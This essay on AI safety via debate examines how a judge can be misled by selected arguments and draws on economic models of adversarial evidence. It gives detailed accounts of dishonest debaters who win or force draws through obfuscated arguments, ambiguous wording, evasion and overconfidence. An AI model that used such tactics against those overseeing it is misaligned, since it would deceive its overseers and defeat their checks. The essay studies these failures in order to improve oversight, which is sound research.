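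The result also depends on how a judge treats the unseen terms. The Alignment Research Center describes a program with 2ⁿ possible inputs and an argument that its average output is about 0. Someone runs the program on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. An estimator that only adds what it has computed raises its estimate to 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0. An estimator that treats the inputs as a fair sample returns 1. If the inputs were chosen at random, 1 would be a much better guess.

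A judge does worse by treating the terms that debaters have selected as a fair sample. In the 300-term debate, half of the revealed terms are worth +2 and half −1, for an average of 0.5. A judge who applied that average to all 300 terms would estimate the total at 150, both after 50 exchanges and after 100.

Sampling is slow to find rare things. Debaters can find a decisive argument quickly because they select what to present, although the same selection biases the debate. In another of the centre's examples, a failure occurs only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Detecting the failure by random trials would take about 10¹⁸ of them, but a debater who knew how the system worked could describe the conditions. Likewise, if one of the 300 terms were worth −1,000, a random sample of 100 would miss it two times out of three, but the low side would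 reveal it on its first turn.

The two methods could be combined where the terms can be listed. A random sample of 100 values of f would estimate p to within about 0.05, and the judge could use this estimate to set the ratio of turns. Even a small error in p leaves some drift, so the sample would have to grow with the length of the debate.

### Debates in natural language

Suppose a treatment helps each of 200 patients slightly and harms each of 100 others by twice as much. If two debaters discuss it one patient at a time, the judge hears about one harm for every benefit and concludes that the treatment does more harm than good. This is the 300-term sum with the signs reversed. But competent debaters wouldn't argue one patient at a time, because the treatment's defender would cite the totals.

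Debaters in Christiano and colleagues' example cannot do this, because the only argument they can make is the value of a single term. Kovařík and Carey's own model has a similar restriction, but they consider the ability to make broader claims critical to debate's success. They imagine two debaters disputing whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, when the judge can inspect only one pixel. One says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. Each claim commits the debater to further claims, until one of them contradicts an earlier statement or says something about a pixel that the judge can check.

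Broader claims would settle the 300-term dispute quickly. If the high side claims a total of 50, the low side can repeatedly halve the disputed range, as Bob did with Alice's primes. Nine steps reduce 300 terms to one, which the judge can check, and twelve would be enough for the first 3,000 terms. The example is consistent with the 2018 theorem because debaters in that theorem may make any claim that fits within the length limit.

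As with the primes, the low side must know the correct total of each half. A computer can add up a few thousand terms. If there are far too many to add, the debaters may only be able to cite individual terms, and the problem of unequal coverage returns. So how well the series represents a real question depends on whether the debaters can make reliable claims about the whole and whether the judge can test those claims.

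Actual judges also do more than add. Speaking order makes no difference in an additive debate, but *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) cites earlier work in which AI judges systematically preferred either the first answer or the second. The earlier researchers recommended judging each debate twice, with the order swapped. Kovařík and Carey mention that anchoring and framing may give the first speaker an advantage in real debates. An opponent's reply may also have no effect, because exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out. Such effects could add to the bias from unequal coverage or offset it, so the formula for the series cannot predict the size of an error in a real debate.

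If a debate were merely too short, more turns should help, but in the series they increase the error. The 2024 study found no improvement with more turns when language models debated before weaker language models. The study calls this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but adds that models trained to debate might learn to use later turns to answer their opponents better. The result does not support the hope that extra turns alone will correct a verdict, nor does it show the growing error of the series.

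## What a judge must know to correct for selected arguments

A judge can learn something about the arguments a debater left out from even a single argument. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an argument chosen because it changes the estimate more than any other would. The judge should then take into account that the debater found nothing stronger.

Suppose a judge wants to estimate the sum of ten hidden numbers, each equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and +10. The best estimate at the start is 0. The debater arguing for a high sum examines all ten and reveals the largest, which is +4. If the judge knows it is the largest, the other nine must lie between −10 and +4, with an expected average of −3, so the best estimate of the sum is 4 − 27 = −23. A judge who just added the revealed number to the starting estimate would get 4. The debater's strongest argument lowers the correct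 estimate because the largest of ten such numbers is usually much bigger, about 8.2 on average.

The size of the correction depends on how hard the high side looked.

| Numbers the high side examined | Best estimate after it reveals +4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | +4 |
| 3 | −2 |
| 10 | −23 |

The judge sees the same +4 in every row. To correct for the selection, it has to know how the numbers are distributed and how many the high side examined, and the argument contains neither fact.

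### Two sums with the same transcript

Sometimes a judge who knows exactly how the debaters choose their arguments still cannot recover the answer. In the 300-term debate, the estimate was +50 after 50 exchanges, although the true sum was 0. If 150 of the terms had been worth +2 and 150 worth −1, the true sum would have been +150, but the first 50 exchanges would have been identical. A judge who has seen only those exchanges cannot tell whether to subtract 50 or add 100.

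If the judge considers the two sums equally likely, its best estimate is 75, the same as before the debate. That estimate is unbiased but always off by 75, too high as often as too low. The two transcripts first differ after 100 exchanges, when the high side in the first sum runs out of +2s. By then the judge has read two thirds of the terms.

To correct for selected arguments, a judge has to know how many arguments of each strength usually exist on each side. An AI judge could estimate this from past questions with known answers, but the balance of arguments may be different on the questions that scalable oversight is meant for.

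### What a judge can infer from silence

Economists have studied the same problem in courts and markets. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between parties who supply verifiable information brings out everything relevant. It finds that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the facts at issue and the parties' preferences.

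A sceptical decision-maker can assume that withheld evidence is unfavourable. Say a seller has ten inspection reports on a house and shows a buyer only the seven good ones. A sceptical buyer assumes that the other three are bad. A seller with eight good reports would therefore show all eight, and sellers gain nothing by withholding reports. To make this inference, the buyer must know that there were ten inspections, that the seller has all the reports, and that the seller wants a high price.

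Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, it can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and sophistication. In their model, a party can disclose everything it knows, so the party that the full truth favours can disclose it. Two debaters in a zero-sum game have completely opposed interests, but this does not help in the 300-term debate because the debaters there reveal one term at a time.

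Kovařík and Carey proved a similar result for their model of debate. If the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, optimal debaters give the true answer, because either of them could reveal every relevant feature alone. The guarantee no longer holds if there is one more relevant feature. For example, suppose the question is whether an odd number of six features have the value 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each side has five turns, one debater can reveal five of the features while the other spends its turns on irrelevant ones. The judge still considers "odd" and "even" equally likely.

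Scepticism could not help with that question, because the debater who wants to keep the judge uncertain would behave the same way in either case. It could help with Kovařík and Carey's question about whether ten features all have the value 1. After seeing five of the features, the judge gave the true answer a probability of about 3%. But the opponent could have won the debate by revealing a single 0, and revealed none. A judge who was certain that the opponent knew every feature could conclude that there was no 0.

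That conclusion depends heavily on how good the opponent's search is.

| Chance that the opponent finds a 0 if one remains | Judge's probability that all ten are 1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 99% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Even when an opponent that finds nine out of ten flaws raises no objection, the judge will still think that the true answer is probably false. The judge would have to know whether the opponent misses one flaw in ten or one in a thousand. Researchers could measure this by planting flaws in arguments, though planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones that occur naturally.

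### Opposed advocates or one neutral investigator

A judge can also learn from silence when one side finds proof more easily than the other. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing opposed parties led to better decisions, even when the lone arbitrator was as well informed as the parties were on average. The advantage came from the burden of proof. If neither party proves anything, the arbitrator can rule against the one more likely to have had proof.

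Suppose half of all claims are true. The supporter can prove a true claim 80% of the time, and the opponent can disprove a false one 40% of the time. An arbitrator working alone finds the proof or disproof 60% of the time.

- The lone arbitrator must guess in 40% of cases and gets half of those wrong, for an error rate of 20%.
- An arbitrator who hears both parties and rejects every unproved claim makes a mistake only when a claim is true and its supporter has no proof, for an error rate of 10%.
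- An arbitrator who hears both parties but accepts every claim that nobody disproves is wrong in 30% of cases.

The arbitrator needs to know which party can find arguments more easily. If it gets this backwards, it does worse than it would have done alone. An AI judge faces the same difficulty, because often nobody has measured the difference in search difficulty between the two sides.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives another reason to use two parties, based on their incentive to search for evidence. In its model, finding evidence takes effort, and the searchers' pay can depend only on the final decision. If a single investigator finds evidence for one side and then equally good evidence for the other, the decision goes back to the status quo, just as if the investigator had found nothing. The investigator therefore has little reason to keep looking after the first success.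 Two advocates avoid this problem because each is paid when their own side wins. The model supports rewarding debaters for winning, but it assumes that the decision-maker can weigh the evidence they find.

### Splitting the difference

A judge who hears two extreme estimates might settle on the midpoint. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models a similar choice in an adversarial court, which bases its estimate on the difference between the most favourable pieces of evidence that the two parties produce. The paper's inquisitorial court investigates for itself and uses the average of a sample. The parties have better information but the investigator is neutral, and neither court is always more accurate.

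In a simple model of debate, two advocates look at the same 100 random draws from a distribution with a mean of 1. One reports the largest and the other the smallest, and the judge takes the midpoint. A neutral investigator would report the average of all 100.

| Distribution of the draws | Average midpoint | Typical error of midpoint | Typical error of sample average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.058 |
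| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Exponential | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.10 |

The uniform and normal distributions are symmetric, so the advocates' exaggerations cancel on average and the midpoint of their two numbers is unbiased. The midpoint is about four times as accurate as the sample average for the uniform distribution, even though the judge hears only two numbers, but about a third as accurate for the normal distribution.

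The exponential distribution has many small values and a few large ones, and the advocates' reports are no longer equally far from the mean. The smallest of 100 draws averages 0.01. The largest averages

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.19,

so the midpoint averages about 2.6. Searching harder makes it worse. With 1,000 draws, it averages about 3.7.

A judge who knew that the draws were exponential and that there were 100 of them could remove the bias by dividing the midpoint by 2.6. With ten draws, the divisor would be about 1.5. The midpoint is also biased for a symmetric distribution if one advocate searches harder than the other. If the high side reports the largest of 100 normal draws and the low side reports the smallest of ten, the midpoint averages about 1.5 instead of 1. An AI judge would rarely know the shape of the distribution or how many arguments each debater had considered, although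 a developer could record the number of arguments.

Many debates require the judge to pick a side instead of a number in between. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, studied a court that chooses between two parties' interpretations of the evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings its party a larger gain if it does. They found that the court's decisions favour the party whose interpretation is less likely and more extreme. This bias disappears as the court gets better at judging which interpretation fits the evidence, or as the amount of evidence grows. In the infinite series, by contrast, more terms made the bias worse because the debaters chose which evidence the judge saw.

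### Juries that take selected evidence at face value

In one model, the judge needs no sophistication. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) considers a jury that has biased prior beliefs and treats selected evidence as a random sample. The parties pay to produce statistical evidence and present only part of it. The jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

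Coin tosses show how this can happen. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and a jury has to estimate p. The plaintiff wants a high estimate and presents only heads, while the defendant presents only tails. Each toss costs c, so a head costs the plaintiff c/p on average and a tail costs the defendant c/(1 − p). After seeing H heads and T tails, the jury naively estimates p as H/(H + T) and awards the plaintiff that share of a sum V. Each party keeps tossing until another favourable result would cost more than it gains, which gives

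VT/(H + T)² = c/p and VH/(H + T)² = c/(1 − p).

Dividing one equation by the other gives H/T = p/(1 − p), so the jury's estimate H/(H + T) is exactly p.

For example, if p is 1/3, a toss costs 1 and V is 1,350, the plaintiff presents 100 heads and the defendant 200 tails, so the jury correctly estimates p as 1/3. If the jury had started as if it had already seen 50 heads, the plaintiff would have presented only 50, and the estimate would have been the same. But a starting bias worth 150 heads is too large to cancel. The plaintiff then presents nothing, the defendant presents about 217 tails, and the jury estimates 0.41.

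The parties here reach on their own the two-to-one ratio of turns that would have corrected the 300-term debate, so nobody has to know p to set it. If the court had instead allowed each party 50 exhibits, the jury would have seen 50 heads and 50 tails and estimated 1/2.

But the result depends on rare evidence costing more to find. Debaters who already knew every term would pay the same for each one, so charging them per term would again lead to equal numbers. The result also requires both debaters to have the same search costs. If the defendant could toss the coin for half the price, the jury's estimate would fall from 1/3 to 1/5. A developer could charge AI debaters for the computation they use, but a model that had seen more arguments for one side in training might need less computation to find those arguments, whether or not that side was right.

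Costs can also discourage parties from speaking. In a model by Emons and Fluet (2009), where two parties can misrepresent the evidence at a cost, one testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected, and they never both testify. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, adding more informed parties can leave the decision-maker worse off, because one party's disclosure can reduce another's incentive to disclose. Froeb and Kobayashi's condition that both parties produce evidence is therefore a strong assumption.

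### Correct expectations about the world

Kovařík and Carey's judge takes revealed features at face value, as the naive jury does, but it starts with correct beliefs about how likely each possible world is, which limits the damage from some of their difficult questions. With ten features that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, all ten are 1 in only one world in 1,024, so a judge who doubts this even when it is true will rarely make a mistake. If all ten were 1 in half of the real questions, a judge with the same beliefs would often be wrong. Kovařík and Carey suggest that failures of this kind might become normal with a biased judge, but they don't settle how well debate works as a judge's beliefs become less accurate.

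They also show how a judge can use the order of the arguments. In an additive debate, suppose each side presents its strongest evidence first. Anything it has left is then no stronger than the last thing it presented. If the answer depends on at most K features and each side has had N turns, the judge's error in log-odds is at most

s(K − 2N),

where s is the strength of the stronger of the two sides' last arguments. This puts Christiano and colleagues' point about stronger arguments to practical use. A judge can apply the same reasoning during the debate and stop once the losing side can no longer catch up.

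The bound is useful when the strength of the arguments falls quickly. If the question depends on 30 features and each side's arguments have strengths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the error after ten turns each is at most 10/512, or about 0.02. An error of that size changes a probability by at most half a percentage point. In the 300-term debate, the last +2 is as strong as the first, so after 50 exchanges the estimate is only guaranteed to be within 400 of the true sum.

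The judge can use the bound only if it knows how many relevant features there are and the debaters present their best evidence. The order of arguments does not affect the final result of an additive debate, so debaters have no incentive to begin with their strongest arguments unless the rules require it. A judge could penalise a debater whose later argument was stronger than an earlier one, but it could not detect a strong argument that the debater never found.

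Another of their results applies when the judge knows how much each feature can matter. Each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature's maximum influence on the answer is half that of the one before. If L measures how much the answer can vary overall, the error after N turns each is at most L divided by 2 to the power √N, with √N rounded down. That is L/32 after 25 turns each and L/1,024 after 100. A judge would seldom have such a ranking for a question about a research project or a policy, because the debate is often about which considerations matter most.

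### Choosing the rule for winning in advance

A judge can choose rules that make the debaters reveal how many arguments they have, instead of correcting an estimate afterwards. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who publicly commits to a rule before the debate. The rule gives each side's probability of winning for every pair of submissions. The judge can verify each submission, and the debaters choose theirs to win under the rule.

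In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage were mostly followed by higher or lower productivity. The minimum wage rose in 40 of 200 historical periods. The politician knows that 32 of these increases were followed by one result and 8 by the other, but not which result followed the 32. Two economists who know all the cases argue opposite sides, and each submits four examples. Both can easily find four, so the politician seems to learn nothing, just as the judge learned nothing from the first 50 exchanges about the 300 terms.

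The politician can learn more by adding an arbitrary requirement, such as that the country's name have seven letters. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have one that fits.

Heckett and Conitzer turn this idea into two general rules. In one, the judge announces a random ranking of all possible submissions, and the side with the higher-ranked submission wins. The wrong side's chance of winning equals its share of all the submissions available to the two sides. If each economist submitted one example, that chance would be 8 in 40, or 20%. With four examples each, the weaker economist can put together 70 sets and the stronger one 35,960, so that chance falls to about 0.2%.

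The other rule works when the debaters know each other's options:

1. The judge highlights a small random fraction of the possible submissions, about 0.45% in this example. The weaker economist will usually have none or one of these, and the stronger economist about 162.
2. A highlighted submission beats one that is not highlighted.
3. For each pair of highlighted submissions, the judge picks the winner at random in advance.
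4. The stronger economist looks for a highlighted submission that beats every highlighted one the opponent could make, and almost always has one.

Heckett and Conitzer show that a rule of this kind can identify the right economist with at least 99.99% accuracy. If the debaters cannot see each other's options, this accuracy is not always possible. Heckett and Conitzer construct cases where the wrong side has at most n options, the right side has at least m, and no rule can bring the error below n/2m.

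The judge could also use random rankings to distinguish the two sums with identical transcripts. In each round, the judge announces a random order of the 300 terms and asks each side for its highest-ranked term. The high side's term ranks above the other side's with probability 1/3 if the high side has 100 terms and 1/2 if it has 150. Over 100 rounds with fresh rankings, this would happen about 33 times in the first case and 50 in the second. The debaters would in effect be drawing a random sample for the judge, so the 200 submissions the judge reads would also be enough for a sum of a million terms.

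Finding the best possible rule is much more demanding. The judge needs a list of possible situations, their probabilities, and the arguments available to each side in each situation. Even then, deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently. For the economists, a rule written out in full would be a table of about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

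Having more arguments for the right side does not always help the judge. Heckett and Conitzer describe a game like rock-paper-scissors. If the right side holds only the move that beats the wrong side's move, the judge can avoid all errors. But if the right side holds all three moves and can't see which one its opponent has, every rule the judge could use has an error of at least 1/6.

The ranking rule requires less of the judge. An AI judge could apply it to a fixed list of checkable facts, but arguments in ordinary language have no such list. If the judge ranked them by their exact wording, a debater could rephrase a single argument thousands of times until one version ranked highly.

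Both rules also favour whichever side has more submissions available, even if that side is wrong. Heckett and Conitzer expect the right side generally to have "more and better arguments", which is close to Irving and colleagues' assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is true by definition in the economists' dispute, where the right side is the one with more examples. In other disputes, the false side might have more facts that are true but misleading, and the ranking rule would then favour it just as reliably. The judge must also be able to reject invalid submissions, because a false argument it mistook for a valid one would count in the liar's favour.

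## False arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

A judge who cannot tell whether an argument is valid has to rely on the opposing debater to point out any flaw. Irving and colleagues intended a debater to lose if the opponent exposed one flaw, however many other arguments the debater had given. This rule favours honesty only if the opponent can find the flaw. Neither debater can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, although the argument may take little effort to produce.

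An obfuscated argument contains a false step, unlike the 300-term debate, where all the revealed terms were correct. Both debaters may know that the argument contains a false step, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the opponent can do no better than guess at random where it is.

### Denying that a number has factors

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. The debaters dispute whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Both know that it does, but neither knows what they are.

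The honest debater can show that the number is not prime without finding a factor. For example, if an odd number N is prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. No prime factor is smaller than X.
2. No prime factor is larger than X.

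At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater does not know which. A debater who could always tell which half of a range held a factor could keep halving the range until only the factor was left, which would take about 1,000 halvings for RSA-2048. Reliably choosing the right claim to contest would therefore amount to factoring the number, which is extremely hard.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the range into many intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false. With a million intervals, an opponent who contests one claim at random has at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of choosing a false one.

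The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest argument has an error that is too hard to find. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who says it is wrong but cannot say where. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost any step in the dishonest one.

A judge that accepts every argument nobody can refute will accept obfuscated arguments, but one that rejects every long argument an opponent doubts will reject honest arguments too. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes said that forced draws worried her as much as dishonest wins, because a method that always ends in a draw is unusable.

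### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in experiments where people played the AI debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first of these, which they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it before a judge who did not. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

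The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose short problems require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

The team wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Its first judges, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, tended to rush. But debates were still unreliable when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In the later experiments, candidates had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful people who would still find the debated problems hard.

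The researchers ran debates, mostly among themselves and with contractors, looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, then changed the rules and tried again. They had dropped an earlier plan to compare large numbers of judgments statistically. Their results therefore show how debates can fail, but are a poor guide to how often they do.

### Rules that dealt with other dishonest tactics

In the early free-text debates, dishonest debaters avoided difficult questions by pretending not to understand, asking questions of their own, or repeating the most appealing part of their case. Barnes and colleagues responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and then object to the other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This structure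 lets the judge concentrate on one narrow disagreement.

Narrowing a debate in this way created a problem when every claim was true but the claims together were misleading, because the honest debater had no false claim to contest. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer that round's claims supported better. The honest debater could choose that question for the next round and explain why the true claims did not support the conclusion.

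Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, one debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg's displacement would increase and so the water would spill over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill over only if the total displacement increased, which it does not. The debater could defend whichever step the opponent attacked by choosing the meaning that made that step true.

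The remedy was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to anything that has happened since. In the iceberg debate, the opponent would ask whether "displacement" included the air.

- If the copy says that it means only the ice, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling.
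- If the copy says that it includes the air, the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases.
- If the copy answers differently when asked several times, the opponent quotes the contradiction to the judge.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers devised substitutes. In one, a debater who received an unexpected answer could return to the original statement and replay the debate from there. This requires some good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

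The debaters also needed a way to choose which objection to pursue. When the choice was random, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and the debate might never end. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times, because exposing it will earn the points back, but a dishonest debater who is looking for a flaw in a sound argument will never regain them.

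Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring to discourage overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever debater was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater on the logarithm of the probability they had given to the correct answer. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater would score 0.02 points more than the honest one on each of the 98 true claims and 5.3 points less on each of the two false ones, finishing about 8.6 points behind.

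### Arguments too long to check

The new rules work best when the honest debater knows where the opponent's argument is wrong. In one debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes argued both sides. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from each pipe, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

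A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But the researchers wanted judges to decide a debate by assessing one small claim, because weighing two large arguments against each other would become harder on subjects the judge did not understand.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published several of these arguments as trees, with the disputed answer at the top and supporting claims branching below it. At the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without looking at every claim.

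Honest arguments could be almost as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano also partly wrote out two trees of honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. At the ends of the branches, where the judge would have to decide, the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities was about 100% versus 96%.

Such small differences matter because an error in any one of many claims could undermine the whole argument. If 30 claims must all be true and each independently has a 4% chance of being false, there is a 71% chance that at least one is false. The judge would therefore have to be very sure of each claim to side with the honest debater. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the opponent gives it 96%. Under logarithmic scoring, the honest debater scores higher only if the judge puts that chance above 98.9%. Barnes and Christiano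 say that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident, and they think it is probably unreasonable to expect this.

Repeating the debate does not help much. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and each debate examines one step at random, it would take about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of finding the error, and reading all 1,000 steps once would be less work. Barnes and Christiano note that with enough resources to check that many steps, one could skip the debate, have both sides write out their whole proofs, and run a checker over them.

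These examples are not strong evidence that such arguments would work against a wide range of experts. Barnes told Filan that the team had looked at a number of the arguments and found them convincing, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. She did not think others should necessarily believe it on this evidence. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues go further in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which proposes a protocol to avoid the problem. They say obfuscation emerged naturally in the earlier experiments and is a likely outcome of training in some settings. The human debaters came across it while trying to win, but they were few and were looking for weaknesses in the rules.

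### What debaters with limited computation can establish

Cross-examination had seemed to strengthen the theoretical case for debate. Without it, debate can only decide problems in PSPACE, even if the debaters have unlimited computing power. This is partly because debaters cannot precisely describe anything longer than the transcript, and they can later reinterpret a vague description. Cross-examination in effect commits a debater to every detail of an argument too long to write down, and lets the opponent ask a saved copy of the debater about any of those details. Barnes and colleagues proved that this extends the game to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

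Real debaters could not find the flaws in such proofs. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. They rely on the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a quantum version of a standard computer model can efficiently simulate any physically possible computer. They suggest that an AI that seems to solve such problems has probably learned something about the particular cases that arise in the world.

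Barnes and Christiano expected debaters to have limited computation, but had hoped that a model's learned shortcuts would let it navigate an exponentially large argument and show the judge only the parts that mattered. They came to consider this too optimistic. They write that if the honest debater has limited computation, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater can verify with its own resources. For debaters that run in polynomial time, they put the limit at the complexity class MA (Merlin-Arthur). This class contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a polynomial-length proof that a fast checker, using random numbers, can verify with little chance of error. They offer this limit as an analogy for what practical debates could achieve.

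Within that limit, debate can still save the judge time. A reader of their post suggested that each debater could write a full argument in advance, so that the opponent could quote any contradiction or unsupported statement. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice. But the debaters must be able to write and read the whole argument, so it can't be much longer than their own computation allows.

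*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how much longer it can take to check an argument when neither debater can find its flaw. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, but a person can judge each step only when it is broken into 1,000 smaller ones, so the full argument has a million steps. If the opponent can identify the one AI step that is wrong, the debaters need to write out only the original 1,000 steps and the 1,000 within the disputed one. But if neither debater knows which step is wrong, the opponent may have to examine all million.

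An expert can be in this position without intending to deceive. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write an argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson. Much of what an expert knows comes from experience with many similar cases. A model might likewise rely on a rule that worked well throughout its training. To defend the rule step by step, it could state how well the rule performed on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to dispute either figure. But as Barnes explained to Filan, an efficient model would not have kept those records, so the opponent would not know which figure to dispute.

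### Whether a judge could recognise such an argument

The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 is unlikely to be a real problem for debate, as Barnes and Christiano themselves say. The honest debater could explain that proofs about primality tests are fairly easy to check but factors are hard to find, and the judge could then disallow arguments that depend on finding factors.

They doubt that most cases would be so clear. An obfuscated argument may differ from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer, but so may an honest argument, because an honest debater may have to replace its intuitions with a long explanation. Length is not a reliable sign of obfuscation either, since their honest trees can also be long. They also point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years, although nobody designed those proofs to mislead.

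Another expert might still sense something was wrong. Barnes thought she might notice in mechanics if a debater avoided a simple argument about energy and used a complicated one about forces. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge in that position would have to rely on the honest debater, who might be unable to explain their suspicion in terms the judge could assess.

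Obfuscated arguments may also be difficult to construct on many subjects. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the debater must spread the chance of error thinly over many steps, which is easy in arguments about a number's factors but might be hard elsewhere. According to a reply, factoring differs from ordinary questions such as finding the best option of some kind. An opponent given more resources will often find a somewhat better option, so one can vary the resources and see whether the answer changes. Someone searching for a factor, however, learns almost nothing until they find it. Nobody has established how many important questions are like factoring in this way.

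### A debate about whether the flaw could be found

An honest debater who cannot find the flaw in its opponent's argument might persuade the judge that nobody could be expected to find it. It could try to show that its own argument is easy to check and the other side's is not.

A reader proposed this to Barnes and Christiano. Barnes agreed that it was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons might be the kind that debate handles badly. For example, a physicist might know from solving many problems that one approach tends to get messy and another stays clean, but have no step-by-step argument for it.

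*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a test that does not depend on such explanations. Suppose Alice claims she can tell which intervals contain factors of a large number. Bob multiplies two primes he chose and gives only the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy claims that no interval contains a factor, Bob reveals the primes and wins. If the copy admits it does not know, Bob has evidence that Alice could not have known the original answer either.

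The test works only if Bob can create a problem together with its solution, and if Alice cannot tell that problem from the real one. Neither is always possible. For example, some cryptographic puzzles ask for an input that makes a scrambling function give a particular kind of output. Bob cannot prepare such a puzzle with its answer, because finding even one such input is too hard.

The copy's answer of "I don't know" is also useful only if Bob's problem is about as hard as the original. In the discussion of the proposal, its defenders acknowledged that they did not know how to define this kind of similarity usefully.

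### The assumption that every bad argument has an answer

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski considers a more general reason to expect honesty to win. He uses "defeater" to mean an explanation that overturns a proposal or argument. He assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, and that every bad defeater has one too. If one statement fooled the judge, the next could then correct the mistake.

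Demski proposed scoring every statement separately. A debater gains 1 point for convincingly defeating the previous statement and loses 2 if the next one defeats its own. It can also concede at no further cost. The larger penalty is meant to stop a beaten debater from continuing with false arguments in the hope of having the last word. Suppose the debate ends after each statement with probability p, and that any lie will be refuted if the debate continues. The expected gain from one more lie is

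1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is negative whenever p is below 1/2. If the penalty were only 1 point, the expected gain would be p, so lying would always pay.

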